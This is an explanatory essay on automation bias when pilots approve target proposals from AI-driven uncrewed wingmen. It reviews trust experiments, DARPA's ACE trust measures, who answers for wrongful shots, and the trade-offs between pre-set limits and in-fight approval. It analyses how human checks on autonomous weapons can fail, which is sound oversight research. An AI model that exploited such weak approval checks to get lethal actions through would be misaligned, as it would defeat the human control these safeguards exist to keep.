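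In a classic 1992 experiment, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. A later study by Mosier's team found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, so experience did not reliably protect pilots either.

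Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did much better in a newer experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets 7 or 10 seconds to classify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadets then received advice, described to them as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

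In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for university-educated members of the public of a similar age. Those figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been tested extensively. This suggests that telling pilots how well their software has performed could affect how readily they accept its advice.

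The researchers also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials. It's hard to tell whether this means that distrust was a much bigger problem than overtrust, because the figure counts anyone who didn't switch answers. The number of trials suggests that this includes cadets whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

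People deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 participants who were not weapon operators watched a quick series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

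When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about killing 61.9% of the time. They had initially been right in 72.1% of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, which is close to guessing. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, so reminding a pilot that she has the final say is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

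Evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. A pilot who sees a red symbol without any reasons for it is closer to the second group. She may be worse off, because she has no first impression of her own to compare with the advice.

Experiments with military pilots and simulated wingmen are more relevant but smaller. In the F-16 simulator study by Scielzo and Lin, a confidence score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack a track, and participants could open each wingman's sensor data to check it. Participants identified significantly fewer tracks correctly in missions where the scores were wrong or initially wrong. Their trust also fell, from an average of 3.8 out of 5 in the better missions to 2.4 in the worse ones.

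A message after each decision told participants whether they had been right, which helped them notice the errors. An F-22 pilot, by contrast, might not learn what her wingman hit until after she lands. The accuracy of the first few scores also tended to determine how much participants trusted the scores for the rest of a mission. In one mission the first three scores were right and the last two were wrong, but trust stayed high. In combat, a few good recommendations could make a pilot less careful when a bad one follows.

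*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force study in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots each monitored four simulated CCA, looked for errors, and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. The pilots were better at telling good wingmen from bad ones. An unreliable aircraft increased their workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. Because looking for errors was part of their task, they were probably more alert to errors than pilots in a fight would be.

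Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, gave 37 French operational fighter pilots and navigators five seconds to choose between two possible ground targets, one proposed by a human controller and the other by an AI drone. When the researchers labelled the two sources as equally reliable, the aircrew chose the human's target 71% of the time. When the AI had the higher reliability score, they chose the human's target only 28% of the time. The aircrew had two recommendations to compare, whereas a pilot approving an uncrewed wingman's shot may have only the software's recommendation.

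Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's classification despite seeing that some of their displays were wrong. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A pilot therefore needs a way to tell when to trust the software, and a general warning to be sceptical could make her more likely to reject correct information.

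Training can't fully prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

### How DARPA measured pilots' trust

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, studied pilots' trust in AI in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which produced the AI that flew the X-62A in mock dogfights. DARPA wanted to know whether pilots would let an AI fly while they did other work, or would keep taking back control.

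The company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with partners including the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to *Automating Flight Control*, test pilots flew in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with sensors that recorded their physical responses. The AI generated commands, and a safety pilot carried them out. DARPA looked at where the test pilot's head pointed and considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers.

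Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation of SoarTech's work, defined trust as too high or too low by comparing three probabilities. *P*<sub>auto</sub> is the chance that the software succeeds at a task, *P*<sub>man</sub> is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and *P*<sub>trust</sub> is the pilot's own estimate of *P*<sub>auto</sub>. The pilot trusts the software too much if

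*P*<sub>trust</sub> > *P*<sub>man</sub> > *P*<sub>auto</sub>

and too little if both signs point the other way. Suppose a pilot would identify 85% of tracks correctly and the software 75%, but she thinks the software gets 90% right. She will rely on it when she shouldn't.

This definition is less useful for weapon authorization than for flying. If the software gets 86% of tracks right and the pilot believes it gets 99% right, her mistake doesn't count as a problem under the definition, because the software is still slightly better than she is. But she would approve its proposals with far less care than they need. A pilot and software checking each other might also do better than either alone, which can't be shown by comparing how well each does alone.

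SoarTech built displays to correct how much a pilot trusts the AI. One showed the AI's assessment of whether it was winning the dogfight, and another showed its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The second was hard to compute reliably. Taylor also concluded that a display must sometimes reduce the pilot's trust in the system, which a company demonstrating its own software might be reluctant to do.

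*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reported a later experiment that ACE partly funded. Pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an AI appeared to fly their aircraft. The researchers recorded their gaze, head position, workload and trust. When a new system helped the pilots divide their attention, their performance and trust rose and their workload fell.

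More trust is an improvement only if the aircraft performs well enough to justify it. The trade publication Halldale reported that SoarTech's next step would be to compare pilots' trust with the AI's real ability. The public can't make that comparison for the X-62A because, Breaking Defense reported, officials withheld the AI's win-loss record on national security grounds.

ACE also measured trust in an AI's flying, with the pilot aboard the aircraft it controlled. The pilot had a personal reason to watch the AI and could feel a bad turn as it happened. A pilot whose wingman is 40 kilometres away gets no such physical cue when its software mislabels a track. Researchers could measure trust in a wingman's target proposals by counting how often pilots refuse planted bad proposals and how often they wrongly refuse good ones, but ACE's published work includes no such measurement.

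### Human wingmen already decide for themselves

Supporters of delegation can point out that flight leaders have never approved every missile their human wingmen fire. A leader assigns targets, and a wingman may then identify one and shoot while the leader is fighting someone else. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to require the leader to approve each shot by an uncrewed wingman.

The comparison has some merit, because human wingmen also make mistakes, as the one who replied "Tally two" did in 1994. But a leader who delegates to another pilot adds a second person's judgement. That pilot can notice that a supposed enemy is flying like a damaged friendly aircraft, ask about it, and refuse to shoot. A leader who delegates to software may remove the only human judgement of a particular target.

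Trust between pilots also has a different basis from trust in an autonomous wingman. Aircrew continually assess one another and their aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A leader has usually flown with her human wingmen, heard them explain their mistakes in debriefings, and learned when each becomes overconfident. A squadron could build a similar record for mission autonomy software, but an update might change the software's behaviour overnight and make part of that record obsolete.

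The history of weapons also offers an argument for delegation, but it is a better precedent for letting a CCA time its launch than for letting it pick a target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces how weapons have taken over work from their operators, from Second World War bombsights that calculated when to release a bomb to guidance kits that need only a target's coordinates. On this view, CCA are the next step. But those older devices worked out how to hit a place that a person had chosen, while software that proposes which aircraft to attack takes over part of the choice.

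### Who answers for a wrongful shot

A human wingman who shoots down the wrong aircraft can face an investigation, lose the right to fly or stand trial, but an uncrewed one can't. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could therefore commit a wrong for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, because its designers and commanders might not have been able to predict or control what it did.

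One reply is that a missile can't be put on trial either, and courts can look to the people who chose to use it. This works fairly well when a pilot names a target and the wingman attacks it, but less well when many people each contributed a little. For example, a company may have trained the software, an official cleared it for use, a battle manager accepted a label it produced, and the pilot approved that label.

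Responsibility should depend on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The pilot had time but ignored contrary evidence on her display | The pilot |
| She had only seconds because the plan gave her too much to do | The commander who set the plan |
| The display hid the contrary evidence | The people who designed and accepted the display |
| A battle manager entered the wrong label | The battle manager |
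| The wingman attacked an aircraft she had not approved | The developers, testers and officials who cleared it for use |
| The target met conditions that were too loose | The people who wrote and approved the conditions |

The first two rows matter most for the time budget. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish operators who never look at contrary evidence, which suggests negligence, from those who see it and defer to the machine anyway. Both descriptions assume that the operator had a fair chance to judge, which was true of the pilot with 36 seconds but not of the one who ran out of time while reading.

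Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the point with Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected combatants in Gaza as possible targets. They cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving a target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. In either case, much of the responsibility lies with those who set the rules.

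Investigators may find it easiest to blame the pilot who gave the authorization. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. To judge a pilot fairly, investigators would need a record of what her display showed, when the authorization request arrived and what else she was doing.

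A human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished. After fighter pilots shot down the two Black Hawks in 1994, only one officer, a member of the radar aircraft's crew, faced a court martial, and it acquitted him. The law of war judges people by what they could reasonably have known at the time, so an honest mistake may not be a crime. But the pilots could explain why they fired, and their answers helped investigators see what had gone wrong. A pilot who approved a shot by reflex may be able to tell investigators little more than that the target's symbol was red on the display.

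### Deciding before the fight or during it

If pilots often rush last-minute approvals, limits set before take-off may be more carefully thought out. For example, a commander can bar shots near the route that damaged aircraft will use to return, and require two types of evidence to label a contact hostile.

The people who set such limits can't foresee every aircraft, and a pilot in the fight may know something they didn't. For example, she may have heard on the radio two minutes ago that a friendly jet had left its planned route because of a fire. Her late decision is valuable when she has such knowledge and the time to use it.

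Limits and late approval can therefore catch different mistakes. Suppose software proposes 100 shots and four are at the wrong aircraft. If pilots accepted bad advice as rarely as the West Point cadets, about 8% of the time, they would approve 0.3 wrong shots on average. If they accepted it as often as Holbrook and colleagues' participants, they would approve 2.3. Limits that blocked half of the bad proposals before they reached the pilot would halve both numbers. The experiments used very different tasks from a pilot's, so these figures only show how much the number of wrong shots depends on whether the pilot can check the evidence.

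The commander's limits and the pilot's approval may weaken each other as safeguards. A commander may write looser limits believing that the pilot will catch any error, while the pilot approves quickly because she assumes the limits have already excluded friendly aircraft. Squadrons could test for this by planting proposals that satisfy every limit but are still wrong. If pilots approve nearly all of them, their approval adds little protection.

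### The human as a bottleneck

Some advocates of autonomy object that an enemy won't wait for a pilot to think, and the delay can indeed be dangerous. If a pilot needs 20 seconds for each request and eight wingmen send requests at once, the last one waits 160 seconds for an answer. In that time, aircraft closing at 600 metres a second cover 96 kilometres, and the wingman may have lost its chance to fire or been shot down.

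Lieutenant General Cropsey, who warned about drowning pilots in data, also wants faster decisions. Trevithick quotes him asking "how do I accelerate my decision velocity?" and adding that speed must not become reckless driving. Software can speed up a decision and still leave it to the operator. In a four-day US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI software helped operators make target decisions faster and with less mental effort, according to TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025). But a faster decision is an improvement only if the operator is still as likely to notice a wrong target, so test results should include errors as well as speed.

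The bottleneck also depends on how many separate decisions the pilot must make. She can select a particular flight of four enemy aircraft in one decision while they are still far away, and let software divide them among the wingmen. She could also direct fewer wingmen, or hand some to a battle manager before the fight. With three wingmen instead of eight, the longest wait in the example falls from 160 seconds to 60.

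Some delay will remain, and air forces will have to decide when to accept it. If an uncrewed wingman is lost because the pilot directing it hesitated over a doubtful track, the air force loses an expensive aircraft but no one dies. It is reasonable to accept that loss to avoid shooting at a friendly crew or an airliner. The choice is harder when the wingman is protecting the pilot, because the same hesitation could kill her. In that case, narrow permission given in advance, such as to shoot down missiles aimed at her aircraft, would protect her better than a request she has no time to read.
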